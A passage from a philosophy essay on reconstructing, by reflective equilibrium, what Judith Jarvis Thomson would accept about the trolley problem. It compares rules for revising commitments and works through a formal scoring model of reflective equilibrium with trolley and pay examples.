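Another way to stay close to the thinker is to change as little as possible. Rosanna Keefe, quoted in Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (2014), recommends balancing theoretical requirements such as simplicity against preserving as many of our judgments as possible. Catherine Elgin argues for respecting initial commitments on the grounds that a set of beliefs may cohere only because someone has ignored whatever didn't fit. Commitments that the thinker held independently of the system tie the result to something outside it.

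The rule doesn't clearly settle the trolley case until we decide how to measure change. A simple count of sentences gives a tie. But if Thomson condemned framing an innocent person and shoving the man only because of s4, dropping s4 removes three of her beliefs, while dropping s2 removes only one. The extrapolator also has to choose a date from which to measure. If he starts from her position after 2008, there is no s2 to preserve.

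Eggleston proposes that a theory can be in harmony with a person's moral intuition either by implying it or by approving of her having it. A utilitarian might think the shove is right and still approve of people who recoil from it, since people willing to push strangers off bridges may do it when it saves nobody. If we count approval as partly preserving the intuition, dropping s3 changes less than it first seemed to.

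Millgram explains why preserving judgments makes sense in linguistics. To write a grammar, linguists ask native speakers which sentences sound right and look for rules that agree with most of the answers. They can overrule a speaker now and then, but not speakers in general, because a language works only if its users mostly know how to use it. English couldn't turn out to have German grammar without anyone noticing. Millgram thinks the method fails in moral theory, but extrapolation may be closer to linguistics. Morality could turn out to be very different from what Thomson believed, but a view that shares almost nothing with her beliefs is hard to describe as hers.

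Small changes can also result in a poor position. Millgram compares the result to a party platform, which politicians alter in one place to keep one faction and in another to keep a second. The factions may all stay, but nobody should expect the platform to be coherent. An exception to s4 for railway switches alone would be a patch of this kind.

The hardest case for the rule is a thinker who undergoes a conversion. Michael DePaul, the main defender of radical reflective equilibrium, describes people who come to accept the worldview of a Marx or a Nietzsche and then reject much of what they used to believe. Anyone who tried to predict their new views by making minimal repairs to their old ones would have missed nearly all of the change. DePaul objects that conservative methods assume we begin moral inquiry with as much of the truth as we will ever have.

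### Suspect origins

One can share Singer's suspicion about where some judgments come from without sharing his trust in certain principles. McMahan trusts judgments about cases much more than Singer does, but he also wants to filter out those whose origins make them unreliable. Citing Michael Huemer, he treats intuitions as appearances, some of which are bound to mislead us. An intuitionist who accepts this can discount the kinds of intuition most prone to bias and give more weight to the rest, and will probably end up with a theory that revises common morality.

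Singer's main evidence comes from Greene's brain-imaging experiments, which also measured how long people took to answer. Greene predicted that the minority who approve of the shove would take longer because they would have to overcome an emotional response, and they did take longer. Singer calls the results preliminary, but he infers from them that reasoning can sometimes override a first reaction, and he thinks the people who overrode theirs gave the rational answer.

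If this argument works, the difference between the switch and the shove has no moral weight, so a consistent thinker must permit both acts or forbid both. A thinker who forbids both can keep s4 and drop s2. To conclude that both are permissible, Singer also needs the claim that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He compares this claim to Sidgwick's axioms, one of which is that no individual's good matters more than another's from the point of view of the universe. He also argues that the claim is unlikely to be a product of evolution, which gave us little general concern for strangers.

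A defender of s4 could turn the same evidence against s2. On Greene's account, people accept flipping the switch partly because killing at a distance doesn't provoke the alarm that killing by hand does. The missing alarm may be the mistake. We therefore can't use the origins rule to choose between s2 and s4 until we decide which reaction is distorted, and brain scans can't settle that. Singer says that Greene's data alone cannot prove any normative view right or wrong.

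Applying the rule to one person also requires evidence about that person. Greene's subjects may show what usually produces a judgment like s3, but Thomson may have arrived at hers differently. Even an extrapolator who knows where a commitment came from has to ask whether she would regard that origin as discrediting. McMahan mentions research in which people favored harsher punishment when there was a bad smell in the room, and almost anyone would disown a verdict on learning that a smell had shaped it. Singer's evolutionary argument is much more contentious, so an extrapolator who applies it to Thomson without asking whether she would accept it is describing Singer's view of her beliefs.

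A belief may not be discredited even if the thinker has rejected its source. Suppose a woman learned in church that slavery is wrong, and later gave up the religion. Singer's list of suspect sources includes discarded religions, yet nobody would expect her to give up this belief on reflection.

### The thinker's habits

The remaining rule is to choose based on how the thinker herself dealt with conflicts. Relevant evidence includes dated changes of mind, successive drafts, replies to critics, and anything she wrote about method. If she had repeatedly given up principles when they clashed with firm verdicts, we would drop s4, and if she had usually given up the verdicts instead, we would drop s2.

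Thomson did one in 1985 and the other in 2008. If we define her habit by the kind of commitment that yields, two revisions in opposite directions establish no habit. Many subtler descriptions might fit both revisions, for instance that she followed whichever argument she had examined most recently, or that she grew more willing over time to question verdicts. DeGrazia and Millum make the same point about theories in general, that any finite set of data is compatible with infinitely many generalisations. An extrapolator has to choose one description of her habit before following it.

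Some of a thinker's habits are also not worth following. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates questions Euthyphro about piety until Euthyphro's answers fail. As Millgram recalls, Euthyphro isn't convinced but remembers that he is late for an appointment. If he usually responded to conflicts among his beliefs this way, imitating him wouldn't tell us what he would accept after reflection. We have to separate his ways of reflecting from his ways of avoiding reflection, and that requires a standard he may not share.

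In spite of these difficulties, there is a simple argument for preferring the thinker's rule to any other:

1. The result of an extrapolation should be the thinker's view and not the extrapolator's.
2. The choice of rule affects the result.
3. So the rule should come from the thinker.

The first premise follows from what extrapolation is, and the trolley conflict supports the second, since s2 is kept under the cases-first rule and dropped under the principles-first rule. But the conclusion also needs the premise that the thinker should supply whatever affects the result. That premise is too strong, because the choice of logic and the decision about which writings to count both affect the result, and no thinker supplies all of this. A weaker and more plausible premise is that where the thinker had her own way of making a choice, the extrapolator shouldn't replace it with his. This supports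 following her habits if she had any, but doesn't settle what to do if she didn't.

### When method and practice conflict

Even a thinker who had a method for deciding which commitment yields may have described it differently from how she practised it. Singer, who has disagreed with a chatbot that represents him, is a useful example. In 2005 he defended the possibility of ignoring all our ordinary moral judgments. McMahan points out that even the fiercest critics of intuitions often base arguments on common ones, citing Singer's *Practical Ethics*. McMahan concedes that this is only an ad hominem point. Singer may appeal to common judgments to persuade readers who rely on them, without relying on them himself. But if he does sometimes rely on them, his practice may differ from the approach he described.

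His stated method is then a general claim, and each appeal to a common judgment is a particular decision that conflicts with it. This repeats the conflict between s4 and s2, this time about his method. If we put principles first, we follow the stated method, and if we put cases first, we follow his practice. If we follow his habits, we have to check how he handled earlier clashes between the two. He may have handled those inconsistently too, and then we need another rule to resolve that conflict.

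One reply is to stop at the thinker's settled practice, because that is what actually changed her views, whereas her account of it may be an afterthought. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose work Singer discusses, told people about a brother and sister who secretly slept together once, using two forms of contraception and without harm to either. Most people quickly called it wrong and offered reasons, such as the risk of inbreeding. When they saw that the reasons didn't fit the story, they withdrew them but still called it wrong. If people can be this mistaken about why they hold a moral judgment, philosophers can also be mistaken about how they revise theirs.

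But preferring a thinker's practice to her stated method applies the cases-first rule to method, and some thinkers would reject that. DeGrazia and Millum set out their method partly to show the standards they think readers should hold them to. If they departed from it in a later chapter, they would presumably want us to correct that chapter. Treating practice as decisive is reasonable only when the thinker made many revisions, the revisions follow a clear pattern, and she never disowned that pattern.

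The other reply is to let the extrapolator choose a rule and state it. He might report that, if we keep the firmer commitment, the Thomson of 1990 still permits the bystander to turn the trolley. Readers who prefer another rule can then redo the extrapolation with it. DeGrazia and Millum expect a similar benefit from stating their own method, since a critic can tell whether he disagrees with their starting values or their reasoning.

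This reply gives up part of the first premise, because the extrapolator has now contributed something to the result. But his claim about Thomson is conditional, and it can be true whichever rule he favors. Declaring a rule doesn't make it a good one. If an extrapolator openly chose to keep whichever commitment suited his employer, his result would still be worthless. He must still give a reason to think the rule suits this thinker.

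Declaring the rule seems the better default, because few records contain enough revisions to establish a settled practice. When a record does, the extrapolator has good reason to choose the thinker's own rule, though he should still say that he chose it. Thomson's two revisions don't establish a settled practice, so the extrapolator has to name the rule he used to reach his answer about s2.

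## Running reflective equilibrium on someone else's behalf

Before applying a rule about which commitments to hold fixed, the extrapolator has to work out which commitments the thinker had. Afterwards, he has to work out what the repaired position implies. Suppose he is working in 1990 and wants to know what Thomson would accept about diverting threats. He has her papers from 1976 and 1985, which both respond to Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who began the debate in 1967. Foot asked why the driver of a runaway tram may steer toward one man instead of five, when a judge may not frame an innocent person to stop a riot. She answered that the driver kills somebody whichever way he steers, whereas the judge would be killing one person to avoid letting others die.

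### The procedure in eight steps

1. Collect the record. The extrapolator has to decide where the subject ends and which writings still represent the thinker. Mahon (2021), in *Murderer At The Switch*, quotes a 1985 footnote in which Thomson said she seemed to have been "blundering around in the dark" in her 1976 paper. The remark doesn't tell the extrapolator which of the earlier claims to discard, so he makes that choice for her.

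2. Separate considered commitments from casual ones. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, compared the bystander with the driver and then wrote, "I shall take it that he may." This could report a conviction or an assumption made for the sake of argument. On the footbridge, she first said only that everybody she had asked condemned the shove. She condemned it in her own voice a page later, when she called wobbling a handrail to make the man fall no less wrong than shoving him. The extrapolator supplies an interpretation of her tone.

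3. Date them. The 1976 paper has no bystander. Its agent is Frank, a passenger whose driver has died of shock, and Thomson judged that Frank may turn the trolley. The bystander first appears in 1985. An extrapolator who dates s2 (the bystander may turn the trolley) to 1976 is assuming that Thomson saw no important difference between a passenger and a bystander.

4. Estimate their strength. In 1985 Thomson wrote that there was "no doubt" that turning the trolley is permissible, but she also defended people who feel uneasy about it. She then imagined that the bystander could throw the switch only by using a nail file belonging to the workman on the side track. She didn't find it obvious that he may, and she gave way only because others told her it was clear. If borrowing a nail file could make her hesitate, she may have held s2 less firmly than "no doubt" suggests. The extrapolator decides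 how much each of these signs counts.

5. List the principles that the thinker proposed or could accept. In 1976 Thomson proposed that we may save the five by doing something to the threat, but not by doing something to a person. In 1985 she proposed that we may make a burden already falling on five people fall on one instead, provided that the means don't infringe a stringent right of his. The extrapolator can add principles she never considered, but he then has to judge whether she could have accepted them. He has more freedom here than at any other step.

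6. Find the conflicts. s4 (one must let five die if saving them requires killing one) conflicts with s2 only if turning the trolley is killing. Thomson said in 1985 that this was plain, and that a bystander who does nothing merely lets the five die. The extrapolator therefore can't rescue s4 by denying that it covers the case, unless he also supposes that she would change her mind about what killing is. Other conflicts depend on what he added at the previous step. For example, Thomson wrote that the bystander "made him pay with his life" for saving the five, but she thought this was a permissible wrong. It conflicts with s2 only if we add a principle against making other people pay for our good deeds.

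7. Choose a repair. The extrapolator supplies the rule for choosing, unless the thinker's own habits supply one. If he keeps the firmer commitment, s2 probably stays.

8. Test the result on new cases. The engineer who can divert a flood from five people to one is hardly a new case, since Thomson said in 1985 that anyone may deflect a trolley, a boulder or an avalanche in this way. A bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself is a better test. Thomson discussed him in 2008, but an extrapolator in 1990 would have to supply both the case and her reaction to it. If the reaction contradicts the repaired position, he has to go back to the sixth step.

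### Rechnitzer's reconstruction of "Turning the Trolley"

Rechnitzer carried out much of this procedure on Thomson's 2008 paper. It helped greatly that Thomson had already written down the position she reached. Rechnitzer drew the commitments and principles from the text, gave page references for them, and marked her own additions. She left out a case about a car driver because it didn't bear directly on the bystander. She also rearranged Thomson's points, introducing each principle where it would best support the commitments.

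The reconstruction begins with five commitments: s1 (the judge must not frame an innocent person); s2 and s3 (the bystander on the bridge must not shove the man); that the trolley's driver must turn it toward the one workman; and that negative duties outweigh positive ones. It also includes two principles that hold only if other things are equal: s4, and the principle that one must not kill five if one can kill one instead.

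Rechnitzer counts a position as being in reflective equilibrium if it meets six criteria:

- The principles and commitments are consistent, and the principles support the commitments.
- The position respects the commitments that the thinker brought to the process, so that there is a plausible argument for every change to them.
- At least some of the final commitments have credibility of their own, apart from their fit with the principles.
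- The principles have theoretical virtues such as simplicity and broad scope.
- Background theories support the position.
- The position is at least as plausible as the available alternatives.

We alternate between adjusting the principles while holding the commitments fixed and adjusting the commitments while holding the principles fixed. We stop when neither step improves the position. Since s2 and s4 are each fixed only while we adjust the other side, either can be revised in a later step.

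Neither of the obvious repairs, dropping s4 or dropping s2, works well at the start. Without s4, the remaining principle supports only the verdict about the driver. Rechnitzer considers dropping s4 a legitimate strategy, but she doesn't pursue it because by 2008 Thomson had rejected the earlier solutions, apparently including her own. Dropping s2 immediately would violate the second criterion. Thomson found s2 very convincing, and a wish for consistency isn't a sufficient reason to give it up. Nobody has yet explained why the bystander at the switch is more like the man who shoves his neighbor than like the driver, and s4 might fit the other verdicts by accident.

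Thomson proceeded by considering more cases. In one, the bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley onto the workman, or turn it onto himself. She judged that he must not turn it onto the workman, because he would be forcing on someone else a sacrifice he could make himself. She compared this with stealing another person's money to give to the charity Oxfam. But she also held that he isn't required to kill himself, so he may let the five die.

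Thomson then took away the option of self-sacrifice and considered a bystander who wouldn't have chosen it anyway. She thought he couldn't decently make the workman die for the five when he would have refused to do so himself. She had no immediate verdict about a bystander who would gladly have died for them, but she reached one by asking what the workman owes. If nobody is required to die to save five strangers, the workman isn't required to consent, and even a willing bystander can't demand his life. So this bystander must not turn the trolley either.

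Every bystander is either willing or unwilling to die for the five, so the two verdicts leave no bystander whom s2 could permit to turn the trolley. s2 now contradicts both s4 and the verdicts on very similar cases. Rechnitzer concludes that Thomson can now defend replacing s2 with its opposite. The principles support many more commitments than they did at the start, and it is hard to see why a bystander whose willingness is unstated should be allowed to do what neither a willing nor an unwilling bystander may do.

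This defense relies on two choices that another extrapolator might make differently. Rechnitzer stipulates that the intuitions about the various cases are about equally strong. If Thomson had been much surer of s2 than of the newer verdicts, those verdicts might not have outweighed it. Rechnitzer also counts the verdict on the willing bystander among those that Thomson held independently of the process, although Thomson reached it by argument. If we treat it as an inference, it has less independent weight against s2.

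Rechnitzer then adds a simplification that Thomson didn't make explicitly. She turns the commitment about negative and positive duties into a principle that replaces most of the others, which leaves three in all. The result is vaguer, because what "outweighs" requires is less clear than what it means to let five die.

Even then, Rechnitzer finds that the position is not in reflective equilibrium. No background theory supports it, and it relies on contested distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, that Thomson took for granted. Nobody had worked out a rival position for comparison. Rechnitzer also cites Frances Kamm's objection that we may sometimes draft a soldier even though we wouldn't volunteer ourselves. If Thomson agreed, she would contradict her own view that we must not impose on others what we would refuse to do ourselves.

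Giving up s2 was therefore defensible, although Thomson had not yet justified her position. An extrapolator can say that she had good reasons for the change without saying that her reflection was complete.

### Thomson's change of mind as a test

The three papers let us check an extrapolation against what Thomson later said. The entries for 1976 and 2008 are based on quotations in Mahon.

| Year | Turning the trolley | Foot's view that killing one is worse than letting five die |
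|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A passenger may turn it | Inclined to think Foot mistaken |
| 1985 | A bystander may turn it | Rejects it |
| 2008 | A bystander must not turn it | Strongly inclined to accept the difference in duties behind it |

The principle Thomson resisted in 1985 was Foot's, and Thomson had already doubted it in 1976, so she was not giving up a view of her own. She did reverse one of her own verdicts in 2008. This record provides even less evidence about how she revises her views than two opposite changes of mind would have. An extrapolator who treated s4 as her settled view in 1984 would have been attributing Foot's position to her.

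An extrapolator who held s2 fixed at some time between 1985 and 2008 would have been right about the footbridge, which Thomson judged the same way throughout. But he would have failed to predict her later verdict on the switch, and he would probably have been wrong about floods and avalanches, since s4 forbids diverting those too.

He would also have been wrong about the question she ended up asking. With s2 fixed, the task is to find a principle that permits turning the trolley and forbids the shove. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, says that on her later view we don't need such a principle, because we were wrong to permit the turn. Mahon quotes her as asking instead why so many people find it obvious that the bystander may turn the trolley. She still wanted to know why negative duties weigh more than positive ones, and said she knew of no fully convincing answer.

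Thomson's earlier papers already contained some of the clues. At the end of the 1976 paper, she suspected that Foot might be right that negative duties are more stringent. In 1985 she admitted that it wasn't clear to her why there should be a special exemption for redirecting burdens. Her remark about making the workman pay with his life also anticipates the 2008 argument. If we hold s2 fixed, these are details for a better theory to accommodate, but if we allow that she might give up s2, they are reasons to think she would.

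*Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a later paper on Thomson's reversal, argues that she was wrong to change her mind, and it may be right. But she had found a serious argument against s2. It drew partly on published work of her own that an extrapolator could have read in 1990.

### What only the thinker has

Our extrapolator could have thought of the bystander who can turn the trolley onto himself, perhaps prompted by Thomson's remark about the workman losing his life, but he could not have had her reaction to the case. He might have inferred from her earlier verdicts that if she lets the ordinary bystander turn the trolley, she would let this one do so too. But then the new case couldn't have tested s2, because he would have used s2 to produce the answer. The case was useful to Thomson because, when she considered it herself, she reached a verdict that didn't follow from s2.

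She could also feel how strongly she held each commitment without having to measure it, and notice when an argument had weakened that feeling. An outsider has only her wording, which may not reflect what she feels, either because it is out of date or because it was guarded. And since an intuition can persist after she gives up the commitment it once supported, only she can say whether she still accepts what she feels.

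Finally, the thinker has the standing to decide. In *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, Baderin (2017) quotes Michael DePaul as saying that the inquirer must resolve each conflict according to what she is most strongly committed to and what seems to her most likely to be true. T. M. Scanlon likewise calls the search for reflective equilibrium essentially "a first-person enterprise." Whether a proxy could stand in for her depends on what we think happens when she reflects.

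### Discovering a commitment or making one

On one view, reflection discovers what the thinker was already committed to. This fits what Rechnitzer calls emerging commitments, verdicts that a new case reveals but the thinker could in principle have found without the process. A proponent might say that Thomson's objection to sacrificing the workman was already part of her view in 1985, and that she needed a better example to see where it led. Her authority over her own view then comes from her better access to it. A proxy with enough evidence could in principle reach the same result, just as a close friend sometimes notices what we think before we do.

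On the other view, reflection partly creates the commitment. Sometimes a thinker's principles imply a verdict she has never held. Rechnitzer says the thinker then has to decide whether to commit herself to it, and if she won't, something else in her position has to change. Thomson's 1985 remark was compatible with either outcome, since she went on to call the wrong to the workman permissible. If this view is correct, the 2008 verdict became her commitment when she accepted it, and a careful reader could not have found it in the earlier paper.

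This differs from a dispute Baderin mentions, over whether reflective equilibrium tracks independent moral truths or generates them. Someone could believe that the truth about trolleys doesn't depend on what anyone thinks and still hold that Thomson became committed to it when she made up her mind.

Defenders of discovery can reply that there was already a fact about how Thomson would decide, which a well-informed proxy might have predicted. To assess this reply, we need to separate two versions of the second view. On the weaker version, she has no commitment until she decides, even if it is already true that she would decide a certain way. If a friend correctly predicts that you will accept a job, he hasn't accepted it for you. This version is compatible with extrapolation, because an extrapolation is only a claim about what she would accept. But it means the extrapolator shouldn't describe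 the result as something she already believes.

The stronger claim is that before she decides, there may be no fact about what she would choose. The outcome might depend on which case she considers first, or on whom she talks to. In such cases, no proxy can be right about her decision, however much he knows.

Thomson's history gives this stronger claim some support. According to Mahon, Thomson said her graduate student Alex Friedman had shown that none of the proposed solutions to the trolley problem worked. He concluded that the bystander must not turn the trolley after all, and she came to agree. She might have met the same argument elsewhere, but it is hard to be confident that she would have reversed s2 without him. By contrast, a proxy could have attributed her footbridge verdict to her with some confidence, because she gave it in 1976 and still held it in 2008, after the theory around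 it had changed.

The discovery view is therefore more plausible for some of her commitments than for others. A proxy should attribute a verdict to the thinker outright only when she reaffirmed it under pressure. If a verdict merely follows from her principles, he can say that she would have to accept it or revise something else, without saying which she would do.

### Whose judgments may enter

The method described so far takes every judgment from Thomson. Philosophers disagree about whether reflective equilibrium should depend on only one person, even when that person is working out their own views. Baderin distinguishes who supplies the principles, who supplies the judgments, and who reconciles them. The table follows her classification and adds a last row for extrapolation.

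| Version | Principles | Judgments | Who reconciles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels, DePaul, Scanlon | Philosopher | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Wolff and de-Shalit | Philosopher and public | Philosopher and public | Philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| Miller | Public | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Early Rawls | Philosopher | Public | Philosopher |
| Extrapolation | Thinker, with additions by the extrapolator | Thinker | Extrapolator |

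Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit developed their version while writing a book on disadvantage. They interviewed people in depth, discussed their own views with them, and revised their theory in response to both the interviewees' intuitions and their theories. Baderin thinks this asks too much of the public and would consult them only for judgments about cases. Her main reason is that philosophers' reactions to cases may already reflect the principles they favor, which would make those reactions a poor test of the principles.

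That worry could apply to Thomson. By 1985 she had spent nine years defending theories that permit turning the trolley, and this may have influenced her reaction to the bystander. But Baderin assumes that the method aims at independent moral truth, in which case it makes sense to replace a biased judgment with a better one. An extrapolator wants to know what Thomson would think, and replacing her verdict with the public's won't tell him that, even if it may give him a better answer about trolleys. He can allow for the bias only by asking whether she would have recognised it and changed her mind.

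Other people's judgments can still be evidence about Thomson's views, because she sometimes deferred to them. In the nail file case, she accepted what others found clear despite her own doubts. An extrapolator might infer that she would go along with a confident majority on similar questions, but her deference had limits. By 2008 she was prepared to reject a verdict on the switch that she thought most people shared.

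Other people can also supply cases and arguments without supplying the verdicts. Rechnitzer recommends this because the outcome depends so much on which examples and principles a person happens to think of, and critics can expose a generalisation that seemed to work only because nobody had tried the right case. Friedman did something like this for Thomson when he went through the proposed solutions and told her what he thought followed. An extrapolator can likewise look for the cases most likely to undermine the position he attributes to the thinker. When he also has to answer them on her behalf, he should mark those answers as his own conjectures, separate from the verdicts she gave.

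## A formal model and two worked examples

The later steps of this procedure, from finding the conflicts to choosing a repair, can be turned into arithmetic. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) did this for reflective equilibrium in general in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, with rules a computer can follow. They wanted to answer critics who suspected that the method was a collection of metaphors that nobody could spell out consistently. The model is also useful to an extrapolator, because he has to write down every choice he makes on the thinker's behalf, and in small cases he can check by hand how much the result depends on each one.

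### The parts of the model

The topic is a sentence pool, which is a finite list of sentences together with their negations. N is the number of sentences, not counting negations, so N is 4 for the trolley sentences. The pool stays the same throughout, so nobody can think of a new case or principle halfway through.

The model also holds fixed a set of arguments, which specify which sentences follow from which. In the trolley example, s4 (one must let five die if saving them requires killing one) implies s1, s3 and the negation of s2. The contrapositives also hold, so s2 implies the negation of s4. The arguments can include inferences that are valid only given some background theory, which lets a basically narrow model include a little of wide reflective equilibrium.

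The thinker's position has two parts:

- The commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. C may not contain a sentence and its own negation, but it may contain a less obvious inconsistency, such as s2 and s4 together. It may also be silent on some sentences. C₀ stands for the commitments she starts with.
- The theory, T, is a set of sentences from the pool that are meant to systematise the commitments. It must be consistent with all the arguments. Any sentence can serve as a principle here, even a verdict on a single case. T* stands for everything that follows from T, including T itself.

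If T contains only s4, for example, then T* contains s1, not-s2, s3 and s4.

### The score

Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, assess a position. All three use the function G(x) = 1 − x²:

- Account: A = G(D(C, T*) / N)
- Systematicity: S = G((|T| − 1) / |T*|)
- Faithfulness: F = G(D(C₀, C) / N)

The vertical bars mean "the number of sentences in". Systematicity therefore rewards a theory that implies a lot from few principles, and an empty theory gets 0. D is a distance between two sets of sentences. To find it, we go through the pool one sentence at a time and add up penalties, which differ slightly between account and faithfulness:

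| How the two sets treat a sentence | Penalty in account | Penalty in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, or both are silent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second set takes a position | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only the first set takes a position | 1 | 1 |
| They contradict each other | 1 | 1 |

The 0.3 penalty gives the thinker a mild reason to accept whatever her theory implies. Faithfulness has no such penalty, since she can add commitments without giving up the old ones. In the last two rows, which matter more for extrapolation, a thinker who stops affirming a judgment loses exactly as much faithfulness as one who comes to affirm its opposite.

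The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = αA × A + αS × S + αF × F

The three weights add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues call a position a full equilibrium if the theory implies the thinker's commitments and nothing else, and no other position has a higher Z.

### The procedure

The thinker alternates between adjusting her theory and her commitments, as in Rechnitzer's reconstruction, but now uses Z to choose at each step. Starting from C₀, she picks the theory that gives the highest Z, then the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory, and so on until neither changes. If several options tie for the highest Z, she keeps her current one if it is among them. Otherwise, the program picks one of them at random.

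The procedure always stops, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many positions, but it may stop before reaching the best one. The *Introduction* to Freivogel and Cacean's *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) compares the positions to the squares of a chessboard. At each step the thinker can see only her current row or column, so she can miss a better square that she could reach only by changing her theory and her commitments at once. This seems to be uncommon in small examples. When Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of starting commitments on a single set of arguments, 95 per cent of the endpoints had the highest possible score, and three quarters of those were full equilibria.

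### The trolley sentences

Freivogel ran the model on the four trolley sentences, with s1, s2 and s3 as the starting commitments. He gave account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. The procedure ended in a full equilibrium, with s4 as the theory and the thinker now holding that the bystander must not turn the trolley.

He doesn't print the scores, but we can calculate them from the published formulas. The table compares his endpoint with the position of someone who keeps her three judgments, uses them as her theory, and rejects s4. Its last row repeats the calculation with a second set of weights, which we chose to show that the order can reverse.

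| | Keep s4, reject s2 | Keep s1, s2 and s3, reject s4 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375 | 1 |
| Z at weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.913 |
| Z at weights 0.52, 0.08, 0.40 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

Both positions score perfectly on account, so they differ only on the other two measures. Keeping the judgments lowers the score by a quarter of the systematicity weight, because the theory needs three principles. Keeping s4 lowers the score by a sixteenth of the faithfulness weight, because the thinker contradicts one of four sentences. So keeping the judgments scores higher only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. The second set of weights meets this condition, and with those weights the procedure does stop at the three judgments.

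In the last two rows, the thinker starts with the same commitments about trolleys, and the same arguments connect them, but the weights differ. The first set of weights comes close to the earlier rule of putting principles first, and the second comes closer to the rule of least change, so choosing the weights is a way of choosing the rule.

At an intermediate step under Freivogel's weights, s4 becomes the theory while s2 is still among the commitments. The thinker then has to revise s2. She can suspend judgment about the bystander, which scores 0.991, or condemn him, which scores 0.994. Both options reduce faithfulness equally, so the difference comes entirely from the 0.3 penalty for suspending judgment on a question the theory settles. An extrapolator who reported that the thinker would, on reflection, forbid the turn would be relying on that penalty. Without it, the calculation gives about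 as much support to the weaker conclusion that she would no longer say the turn is permitted.

At these weights, the position that keeps all three judgments ranks no higher than third. Someone who takes s2 as her whole theory, rejects s4, and gives up her views about the judge and the footbridge scores higher, at 0.975. This is because a theory with one principle gets full marks for systematicity however little it implies. In the *Summary* of their report, Freivogel and Cacean acknowledge this as a shortcoming of the measure. They tried several replacements, but none met all six of their requirements.

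Whether the extrapolator reads s4 as an initial commitment or as a candidate theory can also determine whether s2 has any chance of being kept. Suppose the thinker had been asserting s4 for years, so that C₀ contains all four sentences. Keeping s4 still means giving up s2, but keeping the three judgments now means giving up s4. Each position contradicts one initial commitment, so the two are equally faithful, and s4 scores higher whenever systematicity has positive weight.

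### One set of judgments with two endpoints

In the trolley example, each of the two sets of weights leads to one endpoint. Beisbart and colleagues also give an example, their case C, in which the same weights lead to two. Their sentences are abstract, so suppose that they are about pay. There are two rival principles:

- *Hours*: pay should depend only on how long people work.
- *Output*: pay should depend only on how much people produce.

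The thinker starts with five judgments and neither principle:

- (j1) A watchman, whose output nobody can measure, should earn more for a longer night.
- (j2) If two potters make the same number of pots, the one who took longer should earn more.
- (j3) A potter who works longer and makes more pots than another should earn more.
- (j4) If two potters work the same hours, the one who makes more pots should earn more.
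- (j5) A novelist, whose hours nobody can measure, should earn more for two books than for one.

*Hours* implies j1, j2 and j3, contradicts j4, and leaves j5 open, since the two books may not have taken longer than the one. *Output* implies j3, j4 and j5, contradicts j2, and leaves j1 open. The two principles can't both be true, because they imply contradictory judgments about the potters.

The five judgments are consistent with one another, so the thinker could keep them all, but her theory would then need five principles. At the weights used in the paper (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), this position scores only about 0.82.

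The procedure instead begins with a tie for best theory between *Output* with j1 and *Hours* with j5. Each combines one rival principle with the judgment it leaves open. The program picks between them at random, and in the run the paper describes it picked *Output* and j1. The scores below are again calculated from the formulas.

| Step | What changes | Z afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes *Output* and j1 | 0.970 |
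| 2 | The thinker accepts everything that follows, and so rejects j2 | 0.987 |
| 3 | j1 drops out of the theory | 0.991 |
| 4 | The thinker stops affirming j1 | 0.992 |

Nothing changes after that. She has contradicted j2 and dropped j1. These are two departures in a pool of seven sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)² = 45/49. Account and systematicity are both 1, which makes Z about 0.992.

If the program had picked *Hours* and j5 at the first step, mirror-image moves would have led to *Hours*. The thinker would have contradicted j4 and dropped j5, and her score would again have been 0.992. Both endpoints are full equilibria, and both keep j3. The model contains no reason for her to prefer one to the other, so an extrapolator who runs the program once and reports that she would pay by output is reporting the result of a random choice.

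What happens to j1 shows the effect of the square in G. When the theory fits the commitments poorly, each further misfit counts heavily against it, so at the first step the theory does better with j1 as an extra principle. Once nearly everything fits, one more misfit counts for very little, and the simplicity gained by dropping j1 outweighs it. The thinker therefore loses j1 even though it contradicts nothing in her final theory. If systematicity had less than three times the weight of faithfulness, she would have done better to keep it.

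One could object that a sensible person would reject both principles and say that pay should rise with hours and with output, wherever each can be measured. This principle yields all five judgments and contradicts both *Hours* and *Output*. If we add it to the pool, it forms a one-principle theory that fits everything she started with and scores 1. The two endpoints were therefore the best positions only among those the pool allowed. An extrapolator who finds a tie like this should first ask whether he has left out a principle that the thinker could have accepted. Sometimes there won't be one, but he can't learn that from the model, because it includes only the sentences he gave it.

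### How often endpoints multiply

Freivogel used simulations to find out how common such results are. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over pools of seven sentences and paired each with two random sets of starting commitments, making 26,000 set-ups. When options tied, his program followed every branch.

In 13,621 of the set-ups, at least one branch reached a full equilibrium. Of those, 10,440 had exactly one full equilibrium, and the other 3,181, about 23 per cent, had several. He counted only full equilibria, so a set-up with exactly one could still have had other branches that stopped at a worse position. Nearly half of all the set-ups reached no full equilibrium on any branch.

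The 23 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance that a real thinker has several endpoints, because the arguments were not chosen to resemble anything a philosopher has written. In this model, one starting point can lead to different endpoints only through ties, which are common partly because every commitment counts the same. If we gave each commitment its own degree of firmness, exact ties would become rarer, but we would then be choosing between endpoints that differ in the third decimal place, using numbers we had estimated from someone's prose. A thinker may also reach different endpoints depending on the order in which she meets the cases, which the model leaves out.

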